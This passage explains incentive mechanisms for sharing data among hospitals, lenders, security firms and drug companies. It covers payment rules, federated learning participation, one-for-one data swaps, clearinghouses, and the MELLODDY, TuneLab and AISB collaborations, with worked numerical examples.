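The server doesn't know what records are worth to each agent, so the agents have to reveal it. Each agent sends a message proposing how much every agent should contribute and a price for each agent's data. The mechanism combines the messages so that no agent can influence the prices it faces. This works only if at least three agents benefit from each agent's data. Alkarmi and colleagues have not yet found an algorithm by which real agents would reach the mechanism's equilibrium through a series of messages.

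The externality mechanism does not preserve reciprocity. An agent's utility depends only on how much useful data it can access, so a hospital with unusually valuable records recovers only their cost. In one simulation with three agents whose data differed, one agent's total benefit was 139% of its Shapley value and another's was 80%. All three still did better than they would have alone, but the agent at 80% could fairly complain that it was subsidising the others.

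### When an agent would rather leave

If agents have equal costs and equally useful data, both rules leave everyone at least as well off as they would be alone. When their data differ, the Shapley rule can cause an agent to leave.

Suppose a children's hospital can train a model worth 9 to itself using its own records. It might join a general hospital, which has no use for those records. The general hospital's records alone would give the children's hospital a model worth 6, and both sets together would give it one worth 10. The children's hospital adds 9 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 6.5. It would have to pay the difference between 10 and 6.5. That is 3.5 for an improvement worth 1, so it would do better alone.

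This happens because the rule gives the general hospital credit for value that the children's hospital could have produced without it. The same is true however many records the children's hospital collects, provided that they help only itself. The externality mechanism avoids the problem because it charges by the value of the last record, which is low when an agent already has plenty of data. Alkarmi and colleagues proved that no agent would prefer to leave that mechanism as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. Upfront payments could persuade agents to stay in the Shapley scheme, but the money would have to come from outside it.

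In their test with real training, three agents each held 400 handwritten digits, spread evenly over the ten classes, making them as equal as the theory requires. When records were cheap, all three took part under both the Shapley scheme and the externality mechanism. At ten times the cost, some agents would have done better outside the Shapley scheme, although the theorem for equal agents rules this out. The theorem assumes a smooth accuracy curve and agents that have reached equilibrium, whereas real accuracy is noisy and the agents kept adjusting their contributions. At this higher cost, the externality mechanism gave higher welfare but slightly lower accuracy than the Shapley scheme.

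A federation is sometimes better off without an agent. A hospital that labels scans under a different protocol, or adds a lot of noise for privacy, may make the shared model worse for the others. The externality mechanism charges such an agent for the harm, and Alkarmi and colleagues show that the agent will prefer to leave if its data do more harm than good overall. The Shapley rule is less precise. In simulations with four agents, it kept a mildly harmful agent whose own model suffered from the others' data, because it compensated that agent for the damage. It drove out an agent that benefited from the others' data unless that agent's own data helped them by more than a certain amount.

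### Who joins when data differ

Agents may also differ over whether to join. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, cite a study of brain scans in which some participants got more accurate models from their own data than from the federation, because the federation's data were too different from theirs.

Yi and colleagues model this by spacing agents evenly along a line according to their average data. For hospitals, the line might run from young patients to old. The error of an agent that trains alone depends only on how few records it holds. Joining a federation divides that error by the number of members, but adds the distance between the agent's average and the federation's.

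With the values that Yi and colleagues plot, 25 agents have 100 records each, and an agent alone has an error of 7.9. If neighbours on the line are 1 apart, a federation of 15 is stable. A member at either end has an error of 7.9/15 + 7, or about 7.5, which is lower than 7.9, so it stays. The nearest outsider would have an error of 7.9/16 + 7.5, or about 8.0, so it does not join. In general, the stable size is about twice the lone agent's error divided by the gap between neighbours. It falls to 7 if the gap is 2, and all 25 agents join if the gap is 0.5. It also falls to 7 if the gap is 1 and each agent has 200 records, because agents with more data have less to gain from others.

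A stable federation can be any 15 consecutive agents on the line, so there are 11 possible federations. Which agents end up outside therefore depends on where the federation started. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, since an agent gains nothing by being the only member.

The stable federations also maximise welfare in this model, unlike the equilibria under free sharing. This is because agents have no costs. Each already holds its data and either shares everything or stays out, so it cannot free-ride by collecting less. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the result may also depend on the equal spacing.

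They propose a simple rule for reaching a stable federation. After each training period, the server announces how many agents took part and the average of their data. Each agent works out whether the opposite choice would have served it better and, if so, switches. If nobody joins at the start, the federation stays empty. If it starts with at least one member, its membership settles to within one agent of a stable federation, though the agents at both ends may keep leaving together, finding that they should have stayed, and rejoining together.

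### Changing contributions during training

In the models so far, agents decide how much to contribute before training begins. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian, 2026) lets them adjust their contributions in every round. Each agent trains on a random sample of its data and sends the server its model, along with the number of records it will use in the next round. It raises that number if the benefit of another record would outweigh the burden of contributing it, and lowers it otherwise. The server combines the models by federated averaging. Maleki and colleagues proved that both the shared model and the contributions converge for certain kinds of payoffs.

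In a test with five agents and handwritten digits, three agents increased their contributions to their maximum within about 1,000 rounds, and two fell to zero. The total settled at 46,000 records. Contributions were all-or-nothing because payoffs in this test rise in direct proportion to the number of records, so an agent that gains from contributing one record also gains from contributing the next. In a separate test with diminishing returns, in which each agent lost whatever the others gained, two agents reached their maximum and three dropped out.

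The method finds an equilibrium without changing what agents want, so it does not prevent free-riding. Agents that have reduced their contributions to zero still receive the shared model every round.

### Problems with putting the rules into practice

Sending everyone the model also weakens the threat behind accuracy shaping. Procaccia and colleagues assume that nobody can be kept from using the shared model, while accuracy shaping and the payment rules assume that the server can exclude agents that do not contribute. In federated learning, agents need the current model to train it, so by the last few rounds each has a nearly finished copy and would lose little if the server withheld the final version.

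Karimireddy and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that agents send their records to the server and that privacy does not matter. Their mechanism therefore fits centralised training better than federated learning. The server also has to know how much each agent contributed, which is harder if secure aggregation hides the individual updates. An agent can also undo some of the weakening. In Vijayan and Low's framework, agents share part of their data and use the rest to improve the model they get back.

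An agent that lies about its records can gain even more. Suppose nine hospitals each contribute 26,080 real records under accuracy shaping and the tenth submits the same number of invented records. If the false records do no damage, the tenth hospital receives a model with 94.6% accuracy without collecting any data. Its utility is 0.946, compared with 0.92 for the honest hospitals. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes similar ways to fake model updates. A free-rider can return the model it received unchanged, add a little noise to it, or send the difference between the last two shared models as its own update. The mechanisms need some way to detect false data before they reward contributions.

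All the calculations also treat records as interchangeable. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because a mechanism that counts records gives the same reward for a thousand duplicates of common cases as for a thousand rare ones. The calculations also assume that everyone knows the accuracy curve in advance, although agents usually learn it only by training.

Accuracy shaping is very sensitive to errors about cost. Suppose the server estimates that a record costs the ten hospitals 0.0000009 when it really costs 0.000001. This 10% underestimate ends the cooperation, because the reward for an extra record is then smaller than its cost. Each hospital collects 10,000 records and receives a model trained only on those. If the server's estimate is 10% too high, each hospital still contributes about 24,500 records and keeps a small gain. A careful designer would therefore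 overestimate the cost and accept somewhat less data.

Agents also have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Suppose the full model has an accuracy of 94.5%. A hospital whose records cost 0.000008 each would have to supply about 6,900 of them to receive it, while one whose records cost 0.000001 would have to supply 25,000. If the low-cost hospital pretended to be the high-cost one, its costs would fall from 0.025 to 0.007. Karimireddy and colleagues adapt accuracy shaping to the case where the server knows only how likely each cost is. The server requires less data from agents that claim high costs but gives them a less accurate model than the full one, so that pretending leaves an agent no better off. Honest high-cost agents therefore get a weaker model than the server could have given them, and low-cost agents may keep some of the gain. The server would not need to know anyone's costs if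 agents exchanged data one for one, each receiving as many records as it supplied.

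## Trading data for data without money

Hospitals and universities are often not allowed to sell patient or student records, but they can still swap them. In a data exchange, each agent trains its own model on its own records and those it receives from others. Nobody trains a joint model for the whole group, so an agent's only reward for collecting data is other agents' data.

### Swapping the smaller amount

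Hakim and colleagues propose a simple contract for such an exchange. Each pair of agents compares how many records they have collected, and each sends the other the smaller of the two amounts. If one hospital has 5,000 records and another has 2,000, each sends 2,000. Copies cost nothing, so a hospital can send the same records to every partner. If agent i collects xᵢ records, it ends up with

tᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

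where the sum runs over all the other agents j. An agent that collects nothing receives nothing.

Suppose the ten equal hospitals from the last section sign this contract and each collects 3,000 records. Each then has 30,000 records, and at that point one more is worth about 0.00000019 to a hospital and costs 0.000001 to collect. Two checks show whether any hospital would change its amount:

- If a hospital collects one more record, its partners have no extra record to swap for it. It gains a single record worth about a fifth of what it cost.
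- If it collects one fewer, it loses that record and one from each of its nine partners. The ten records were worth about 0.0000019, almost twice what it saves.

It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for each hospital to collect 3,000 records. Hakim and colleagues prove that checking small changes is enough, because larger ones are never more attractive. The hospitals pass the first check whenever each ends up with at least 10,000 records, and the second whenever each ends up with at most about 46,400. It is therefore an equilibrium for every hospital to collect the same number of records, as long as that number is between 1,000 and about 4,640.

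| Each hospital collects | Each ends up with | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, working alone | 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.920 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 93.0% | 0.929 |
| 3,000 | 30,000 | 93.8% | 0.935 |
| 4,640 | 46,400 | 94.1% | 0.936 |

Even the lowest equilibrium is better than working alone, and the highest reaches the welfare optimum. A hospital that drops one record loses ten. If the ten hospitals shared everything and one of them collected one record fewer, the group as a whole would also lose ten. Each hospital therefore takes into account the full value of its records to the group, although it cares only about itself.

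### Why there is a best equilibrium

The contract has an equilibrium whatever the agents' costs, but this is hard to see from the amounts they collect. An agent that wants ten records in total and has one partner collects ten if the partner collects none, but only five if the partner collects five. Because one agent may collect less when another collects more, it is not obvious that their choices will settle.

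Hakim and colleagues look instead at the total each agent ends up with. Suppose three agents have higher totals than Hospital A. Each record A collects brings it three more, so collecting a quarter of a record raises its total by one. If other agents raise their totals, more of them may be above A. A would then need to collect less to raise its total, so it will aim at least as high as before. Economists call a game supermodular when higher choices by some players encourage higher choices by the rest.

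If every agent starts with the lowest possible total and keeps adjusting, the totals can only rise. They eventually stop rising because extra data become worth less and less, and the agents settle at the lowest equilibrium. If the agents start with very high totals, the totals can only fall, and the agents settle at the highest equilibrium.

Every agent does at least as well at the highest equilibrium as at any other. When the others' totals rise, an agent can reach any given total by collecting the same amount of data or less. At the highest equilibrium, it could therefore keep its total from a lower one without collecting more, so it would choose a different total only if that were at least as good for it. Hakim and colleagues also prove that no other amounts under this contract, whether in equilibrium or not, would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

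A different contract might still do better, as an example with unequal costs shows. Suppose a record costs five of the ten hospitals 0.000001 and the other five 0.000008. The highest equilibrium follows from settling the most reluctant hospitals first:

1. Work out the total at which each hospital would stop if every record it collected brought it nine more. This is about 11,600 for a high-cost hospital and 46,400 for a low-cost one.
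2. Fix the high-cost hospitals at 11,600. Each collects a tenth of that, 1,160 records, and receives the same number from each partner.
3. Let the low-cost hospitals continue. Beyond 1,160 records they can swap only with each other, so each extra record brings four more. They stop at a total of about 29,200, for which each has to collect about 4,690.

| | Low-cost hospital | High-cost hospital |
|---|---|---|
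| Utility working alone | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| Utility with free sharing | 0.928 | 0.930 |
| Utility with one-for-one swaps | 0.934 | 0.922 |

The free-sharing row assumes that the low-cost hospitals split the work evenly. Swapping leaves every hospital better off than working alone, but total welfare is slightly lower than with free sharing, which the high-cost hospitals would prefer. When swapping, the high-cost hospitals have to collect records at eight times a low-cost hospital's cost because they have nothing else to offer.

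### When agents report their interests honestly

To reach the highest equilibrium, somebody has to know every agent's costs and benefits. Hakim and colleagues imagine a coordinator that asks agents for this information and tells each one how much data to collect. An agent might lie about its costs or benefits to make its partners collect more.

Suppose one hospital needs ten records, worth 100 to it in total, and another needs eight, worth 20 in total. Each record costs 1 to collect. If both are honest, the coordinator tells the first to collect six and the second to collect four. They swap four records each, and the first nets 94. If the first hospital pretends to want no data, the coordinator tells the second to collect all eight. The first then secretly collects five, swaps them for five of the second's eight, and nets 95.

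This trick works only if the coordinator's instructions are not binding. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the coordinator can make agents collect exactly what it tells them to, or under a milder rule that excludes agents that contribute too little and gives no credit for contributing extra. Under the milder rule, the hospital that claimed to want no data could not swap any. Exaggerating its interest would not help, since it would have to collect records that cost more than the extra data are worth.

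### Trading usefulness instead of records

A one-for-one swap treats all records as equally useful, but a children's hospital may get little from a general hospital's scans. In *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing*, Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues (2024) propose that agents balance the usefulness of the data instead of the amount. Their condition for agent i is

Σ pᵢ(S) × uᵢ(S) = Σ pⱼ(S) × hⱼᵢ(S)

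The left side is what agent i expects to gain, summed over every possible group S of other agents. The term pᵢ(S) is the probability that i receives that group's data, and uᵢ(S) is how much the data improve i's model. The right side is what i expects to give, summed over every other agent j and every group S that includes i. The term hⱼᵢ(S) is the part of j's improvement credited to i, usually by Shapley value.

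Suppose Hospital A's scans help only Hospital B, B's help only C, and C's help only A. No two hospitals can make a swap that helps both, but a clearinghouse, a central party that arranges the trades, can have A give its data to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Recipient | Source of the data | Gain in accuracy each time | How often it receives them | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 4 points | 75% of rounds | 3 points |
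| B | A | 6 points | 50% of rounds | 3 points |
| C | B | 3 points | Every round | 3 points |

Each hospital gives and receives three points on average. The least useful link in the circle, from B to C, limits what everyone gets. In any single round, A may give its scans to B and receive nothing, so the arrangement suits hospitals that trade repeatedly with fresh data. Hakim and colleagues point out that such models also leave out the cost of collecting the data.

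Bhaskara and colleagues prove that finding the balanced exchange with the highest welfare is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They offer faster algorithms that allow a small imbalance. If each agent's benefit depends only on how much data it receives, and it credits others in proportion to how much they supply, the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest welfare. If agents instead assign credit by Shapley values and their data overlap, the guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows. For 20 agents, the constants in the proof guarantee at most about 2% of the highest welfare.

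The algorithm did far better than that guarantee in a simulation on part of Manhattan's road network. Each of 20 agents had between two and nine simulated measurements of the delay on every street along its route, and wanted more precise estimates. The algorithm's trades produced 1.8 times the total benefit of the best pairwise trades, which were fairly easy to beat because each agent had only one partner.

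### Exchanges that no group wants to leave

The exchange with the highest total benefit may be unstable. In an example from Bhaskara and colleagues, applied here to 100 hospitals, each hospital in a ring has data that help the next, and each gains 1 when all of them trade round the ring. Two neighbours also have data worth almost 10 to each other, so they would do better to leave and trade as a pair. Any exchange that the pair would not leave has a total benefit below 40, compared with 100 for the full ring.

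One of the two could also break up the ring by hiding the data that its other neighbour wants. Bhaskara and colleagues describe a rule that removes the incentive to hide anything. The clearinghouse finds the ring that gives its members the largest equal gain, lets them trade, removes them and repeats. An agent that hides data or a task can only make its own rings less valuable. However, the rule can achieve only a small fraction of the highest possible welfare.

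Economists call an exchange core-stable when no group gains by leaving. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies*, by Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2024), opens with an example of how stability can conflict with fairness, which requires everyone to give as much as they receive. Sharing no data is fair, and sharing all of it is stable because no group can offer its members more, but it is difficult to satisfy both conditions at once. Akrami and colleagues prove that an exchange satisfying both always exists, as long as extra data never hurt an agent and the benefit of data has no sudden jumps. Their version of stability is stricter than that of Bhaskara and colleagues, because a group that leaves may trade unfairly among its own members.

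In an example adapted from *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (Akrami and Chaudhury, 2026), hospitals A and B each need one more dataset, which is worth 1 and could come from either of the other two hospitals. Hospital C needs nothing.

| Exchange | Fair? | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares everything | No: C gives 1 and receives 0 | Yes |
| A and B swap half their data, and C shares nothing | Yes: A and B give and receive ½ | No: A and B could each get 1 |
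| A and B swap all their data, and C shares nothing | Yes: A and B give and receive 1 | Yes |

The others don't need C's data here, but the same rule would exclude C even if it held the only scans of a rare disease. C wants nothing that the others could give in return, so exact fairness prevents it from contributing anything useful. A new clinic that needs data is also excluded, because it has none to offer. Money would solve both problems, since C could sell its scans and the clinic could buy some.

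Akrami and Chaudhury settle when agents can find a fair and stable exchange efficiently. They developed the results with ChatGPT 6.0 (Astra) and verified the proofs. The answer depends on how the datasets interact:

- When datasets overlap, reducing what one agent sends makes the others' data more valuable. An algorithm can start with everyone sharing everything and cut back the agents that give too much, without leaving anyone else with too little credit.
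- When datasets complement each other, as one hospital's scans and another's genetic tests might, cutting back one agent also lowers the others' credit. Each correction can create a new imbalance. Finding even an approximate solution is then PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as a family of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it.

Even the efficient algorithm may be impractical. For ten hospitals that accept an imbalance of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proof's upper limit is nearly four billion estimates of one hospital's credit, and each estimate can involve training several models. Real cases may need far fewer estimates.

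*On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* drops the fairness condition and accounts for the harm agents suffer by sharing data, such as losing privacy or an advantage over competitors. A stable exchange still exists if extra data bring diminishing returns and sharing each extra record does at least as much harm as sharing the last. Without those conditions, one may not exist even with three agents. Finding a stable exchange is also PPAD-hard, although in simulations the number of steps needed grew in proportion to the number of agents.

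### What the clearinghouse sees

Bhaskara and colleagues describe a clearinghouse that receives every agent's data and learning task, trains the agents' models, measures how much each dataset improved them, and sends back only the finished models. The agents never see each other's records, but the operator sees all of them. The data is therefore as exposed to court orders as in ordinary centralised collection, though the process produces ten models instead of one.

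Akrami and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep its records and use them to compute gradients for another agent's model, sending only the gradients. Gradients can still reveal the records. Secure aggregation would hide each agent's gradients, but the clearinghouse then could not tell how much credit each agent should get. Adding noise would make the data less useful, so a hospital that protected its patients more would get less in return.

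The one-for-one contract needs less from a central party, which only has to know amounts, costs and benefits. But the hospitals send records directly to each other. In the ten-hospital example, nine other hospitals would hold a copy of each record, and any of them could lose or misuse it.

### Fake records and resale

Hakim and colleagues assume that all records are genuine, equally useful and distinct, and they leave fabricated data as an open problem. A participant can gain by inventing records, as it can under accuracy shaping. If nine hospitals collect 4,640 records each and a tenth invents the same number, the tenth receives about 41,800 real records without contributing any. It cannot gain more by inventing more, because its partners have only 4,640 records each to swap. Honest duplicates cause a milder version of the problem.

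Rasouli and Jordan (2021), in *Data Sharing Markets*, assume that agents share their data fully and truthfully, and argue that an outside auditor could ensure this. But they note that an agent can easily degrade the data it sends to one partner without affecting what the others get, so an auditor would have to check every copy. A clearinghouse that trains on the data has an advantage because it can measure whether the data improve a model, though the accuracy of its measurements depends on test data that someone must supply.

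Resale can undermine one-for-one swaps even if all the records are genuine. Suppose nine hospitals have 4,640 records each and the tenth has collected only 1,000. The tenth trades with the others one after another, passing off what it has received as its own:

| Partner | Records the tenth hospital receives | Records it then holds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 2,000 | 4,000 |
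| Third | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Remaining six | 4,640 from each | 35,840 |

An honest hospital that collected 1,000 records would end up with 10,000. The reseller's utility is 0.938, slightly higher than the 0.936 it would get by collecting its full share. If all nine partners also trade with each other, they may notice that they have received the same records twice. The duplicates are harder to spot if the partners don't all trade with each other or if the reseller alters the records. Swapping all the records at the same moment would prevent reselling. Sending gradients instead of records would also prevent it, because the recipient would have no records to resell.

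### When some pairs cannot trade

Rivals may refuse to trade with each other, and the law may forbid some swaps. Hakim and colleagues extend their contract to this case by adding up each agent's swaps only with its permitted partners. For the ten equal hospitals, the highest equilibrium depends on how many partners each has:

| Partners per hospital | Each collects | Each ends up with | Utility |
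|---|---|---|---|
| 2, in a ring | 6,930 | 20,800 | 0.929 |
| 4, in two rival groups of five | 5,850 | 29,200 | 0.932 |
| 9 | 4,640 | 46,400 | 0.936 |

Hospitals with fewer partners collect more data themselves but end up with less in total. Two partners still provide more than half of the improvement over working alone, so a federation may be worth joining even if many pairs of hospitals in it are not allowed to exchange data.

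When some hospitals cannot trade with each other, one hospital's collecting more data can also leave another with less. Suppose B trades with both A and C, but A and C cannot trade with each other, and B wants 21 records in total. If C collects 5, B collects 8, swaps 8 with A and 5 with C, and reaches 21. If C collects 93, B needs to collect only 7, because it can get 7 from each partner. A then receives 7 records from B instead of 8. There may therefore be no single equilibrium that every agent prefers. Hakim and colleagues still give an efficient way to find an equilibrium that cannot be improved for one agent without hurting another, and honest reporting remains an equilibrium if the coordinator can enforce its instructions.

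### Exchanges in use

Security companies exchange data about cyberattacks on similar principles. The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit whose members use an automated platform to share signs of attacks, such as malicious files and web addresses. When the platform was new, Computerworld reported that each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An algorithm gave five points for an item it had not seen before and ten for each piece of context, such as the likely attacker. A member could meet the target by sharing 400 new items a day, each with two pieces of context.

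In Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*, a new member of the alliance's board writes that the alliance allows neither free riders nor companies that would rather pay than share. The ISAO Standards Organization also lists a minimum sharing requirement for all members. This resembles the milder enforcement rule of Hakim and colleagues, but with a central platform instead of separate swaps. Scoring new items more highly discourages duplicates and resale, but a fixed minimum gives members no reason to share more than that. Attack data are easier to exchange than medical records because security companies come across them in their ordinary work and most of the data describe attackers instead of patients.

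British lenders have long exchanged data on how people repay their debts. Under the rule quoted in ABCUL's *Principles of Reciprocity*, a guide for credit unions, lenders receive the same level of credit data that they contribute and should contribute all they have. Credit reference agencies collect the data and distribute it to lenders. According to Experian, one of the agencies, a lender that refuses to comply may lose access. The rule matches the kind of data instead of the amount, so a small lender that reports its few accounts in full can see equally detailed data from much larger ones. Lenders still pay the agencies for the pooled data.

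The weak point of the British system is that an exclusive set of market participants writes its rules. The financial regulator, the FCA, counted this among the features that make it harder for new firms to enter the market. The remedies in its *Credit Information Market Study Final Report* include compulsory sharing with designated agencies, a review of the reciprocity rules and a new governing body.

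Reciprocity also used to govern data on lending to businesses. A bank that has just started lending, like the new clinic with no records, needs other lenders' data most when it has least to offer in return. According to the UK government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024*, newer banks wanted the underlying records so that they would not have to rely on the agencies' credit scores. The government has since set up a statutory scheme for sharing these data.

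## Drug companies that train models with their rivals

A drug company would struggle to join a data exchange like those in the last section. Its records show which molecules it has tested and for which diseases, and a competitor could use them to copy its plans. But each company holds only part of what the industry has learned from decades of testing. Ten companies therefore tried sharing model updates instead of records, in a project called MELLODDY that ran from 2019 to 2022.

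### How MELLODDY kept the companies' work apart

Before paying chemists to make a molecule, the companies wanted to predict whether it would act on the intended protein, how the body would absorb and clear it, and whether it would be toxic. An assay is a lab test that measures one such property. According to the consortium's own paper, *MELLODDY* (2022), the ten companies held more than 2.6 billion results from over 40,000 assays on over 21 million molecules. Those results cover about 0.3% of the possible pairs of molecule and assay, and the model was meant to predict the rest.

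The model had a shared part and a private part:

1. Each company converted its molecules into a standard format, a long list of zeros and ones that records which chemical fragments a molecule contains.
2. The shared layers, which all ten companies trained together, turned this list into a shorter list of numbers describing the molecule.
3. Each company had its own output layer, which turned those numbers into predictions for its own assays.
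4. In each round, a company updated its output layer at home and sent out only its update to the shared layers. Secure aggregation hid each company's update inside the sum.

Suppose one company measures liver toxicity and another measures how quickly the body removes a drug. If both results depend on how easily a molecule dissolves in fat, both companies' updates push the shared layers towards detecting that property. Neither company learns what the other measures, and they don't have to agree on a common set of assays.

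The companies also had to hide how much their molecules overlapped. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even which of a rival's molecules resemble one's own is sensitive information. This secrecy makes testing harder. If Company A trains on a molecule almost identical to one in Company B's test set, B's score will look better than it should. Researchers normally prevent this by comparing all the molecules and putting similar ones in the same set. The MELLODDY companies needed a rule for dividing their molecules that each could apply without seeing the others'.

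### What the companies gained

All ten companies got better models than they could train alone, but the gains in accuracy were small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports improvements of 4% for predicting whether a molecule is active and 2% for predicting how active it is. These figures are shares of the distance between the old score and a perfect one:

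*improvement = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

A company whose model scored 0.70 on the first task would therefore reach about 0.712, and one that scored 0.35 on the second would reach about 0.363.

The gain was larger in conformal efficiency, which is the share of molecules for which a model gives a single answer at a chosen level of confidence. The model leaves the question open when the evidence is too weak. Conformal efficiency rose by a median of 12% across the companies. *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022) proposes the measure for projects like MELLODDY. The measure matters to chemists because they mostly want predictions for molecules that nobody has tested yet. Improvements were also markedly higher for assays of safety and of how the body processes a drug.

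The companies that contributed the most data gained the least, and those that contributed a little gained more. Andrew Buchanan, formerly of AstraZeneca, one of the ten companies, says in Amsen (2026), *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." The accuracy curve from the section on free-riding predicts this. Suppose one company holds 600 million of the 2.6 billion results and another holds 60 million. If the large company's own model falls 3 points short of the best possible accuracy, the small company's falls 9.5 points short. A model trained on all 2.6 billion results falls 1.4 points short for both. The large company therefore gains 1.6 points and the small one gains about 8, although the large one supplied ten times as much data. If the two compete, the large company's contribution has mostly helped its rival.

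World Pharma Today's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* puts the budget at €18.4 million, of which the drug companies contributed €10 million and public grants covered nearly all the rest. That averages €1 million per company. If making and testing a molecule costs €2,000, a company recovers its €1 million once the better model saves it from making 500 useless ones. A large company makes many thousands of molecules a year, so even a small gain in accuracy could recover that contribution, though it might not also cover the years of negotiation and data preparation. In *Paper comment* (2023), a former student of project leader Hugo Ceulemans recalls how painful it was to get started.

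Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who took part in MELLODDY, describes it as an experiment to understand the technology. By that standard it succeeded, because it showed that ten rivals could train models together without revealing their data, and later projects could build on it.

### TuneLab: models in return for training

Eli Lilly avoids the problem of sharing equally among unequal rivals by owning the models itself. In September 2025 it launched TuneLab, which gives selected biotech firms access to models trained on Lilly's research data. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Lilly Launches AI Drug-Discovery Platform for Biotech Partners* reports Lilly's estimate that the data cost over $1 billion to produce and cover hundreds of thousands of molecules.

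Partners help improve Lilly's models through federated learning. According to Drug Discovery News' *Eli Lilly's new AI platform could boost biotechs' productivity*, Lilly started with 18 models, does not charge selected partners and makes no claim on their intellectual property. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, names Circle Pharma and insitro among the first partners and says TuneLab runs on software from Rhino Federated Computing.

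The exchange gives a biotech with a few thousand test results the benefit of a billion dollars' worth of data, which it could never afford itself. Lilly gets to train its models on molecules unlike its own, and its researchers can use the improved models too. The partners mostly work on narrower problems than Lilly does, so giving them a better model threatens Lilly less than giving one to another large drug company would.

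Lilly chooses its partners carefully rather than tying the quality of each partner's model to how much that partner contributes. Amsen reports that by April 2026 it had accepted about 50 of more than 600 applicants, after interviews that examined the rigour of their science. Lilly can use interviews to keep out firms with poor data, but not to learn how much of its data an accepted firm later uses for training. Aliza Apple, who runs TuneLab, told Amsen that improving the models was the whole premise of the project, but the article gives no figure for how much they have improved.

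### The AISB network: joint training of protein-structure models

The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network is closer to MELLODDY, with nine large drug companies as members. Apheris, a software company in Berlin, supplies the technology and arranges the contracts. Members choose which joint projects to enter, and only a project's participants receive its model.

The first project concerned the shapes that proteins and drug molecules form when they bind. OpenFold3, an open-source model from Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University, predicts these shapes, but public data contain few examples with drugs. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive has about 10,600 such structures. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the project, and Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October 2025. Together the five companies had 20,167 private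 structures, enough to roughly triple the relevant training data.

They trained on 80 fast processors, 16 for each company, for nearly a month. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the server combined the companies' updates only after every company had finished its share of the round, so that all five contributed equally. Each round therefore had to wait for the slowest company, and a delay of 24 seconds a round would add more than three hours over 500 rounds. Each update was about 2 gigabytes, so in 500 rounds a company would send a terabyte and receive about the same. If a structure file is a megabyte or two, a company's 4,000 or so structures would fit in less than 10 gigabytes. As with Google's keyboard, sending the updates takes far more communication than sending the data would have.

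Apheris' *Insights into the unknown* gives results on 1,056 private structures that the companies had held back for testing. A predicted position for the drug molecule counts as correct if it is within two ångströms (about the width of an atom) of the real one.

| | Public OpenFold3 | After joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positions | 28.9% | 46.8% |
| High-quality predictions of the contact between drug and protein | 35.6% | 52.1% |

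The joint model also beat the best public model by 10 to 11 percentage points on both measures. MELLODDY's gains were much smaller, but they were measured against what each company could train on its own data, whereas the public model in this table was trained without any private data. A company deciding whether to join needs to know how the joint model compares with OpenFold3 trained on that company's own structures. Apheris, which sells the software, reports that the joint model beat every one of those company-trained models too, but its summary does not give the margin.

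The members' later choices are better evidence. In 2026 three of the first five companies, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson, founded a second project, AISB Bind, with AstraZeneca. The other two, Astex and Takeda, are not among the founders. The project will train a model to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins, using structures, measurements of binding strength and large-scale screening results. The three returning companies therefore thought another round worth paying for, and AstraZeneca joined despite MELLODDY's modest gains.

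| | Who takes part | What each gives | What each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELLODDY | Ten drug companies | Updates from its test results, and about €1 million on average | Better predictions for its own assays |
| TuneLab | Lilly and about 50 biotech firms | Updates from its own data | Free use of Lilly's models |
| AISB, first project | Five drug companies | Updates from several thousand structures | The joint model, which the participants own |

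Outsiders may get little from the AISB model. Amsen writes that the training will improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris says the model's parameters belong to the participating members. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, quoting an earlier report in Nature, says there were no plans to offer the model to anyone else. If only five companies can use the model, the public benefits only from the drugs they develop with it, which weakens the case for collecting more data than the members need.

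### Why a rival might spoil the model

Free-riders contribute too little but do not want to harm anyone, whereas a competitor may gain from harming the others. If two companies are racing to develop the same kind of drug, each benefits when the other's predictions get worse.

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study this with a simple game. Each of N companies estimates the same unknown number from its own data and reports its estimate to a server, which returns the average. A company's reward is

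*reward = average squared error of the others − λ × its own squared error*

where λ measures how much it cares about its own accuracy compared with harming the others.

Suppose ten companies each have an estimate with an average squared error of 1. If all report honestly, the average has a squared error of 0.1. Let λ be 1, and let a squared error of 1 be worth $1 million. One company adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3 to its report. This shifts the average by a tenth of that number, which adds 0.09 to every rival's squared error. The company knows the number it added, so it can subtract a tenth of it from the average. It gains $90,000 and still has a squared error of 0.1.

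The more a company lies, the more it gains. The others can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own data, but as long as they use the average at all, a company still gains by lying. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no Nash equilibrium with finite lies, and conclude that collaboration is useless without new rules.

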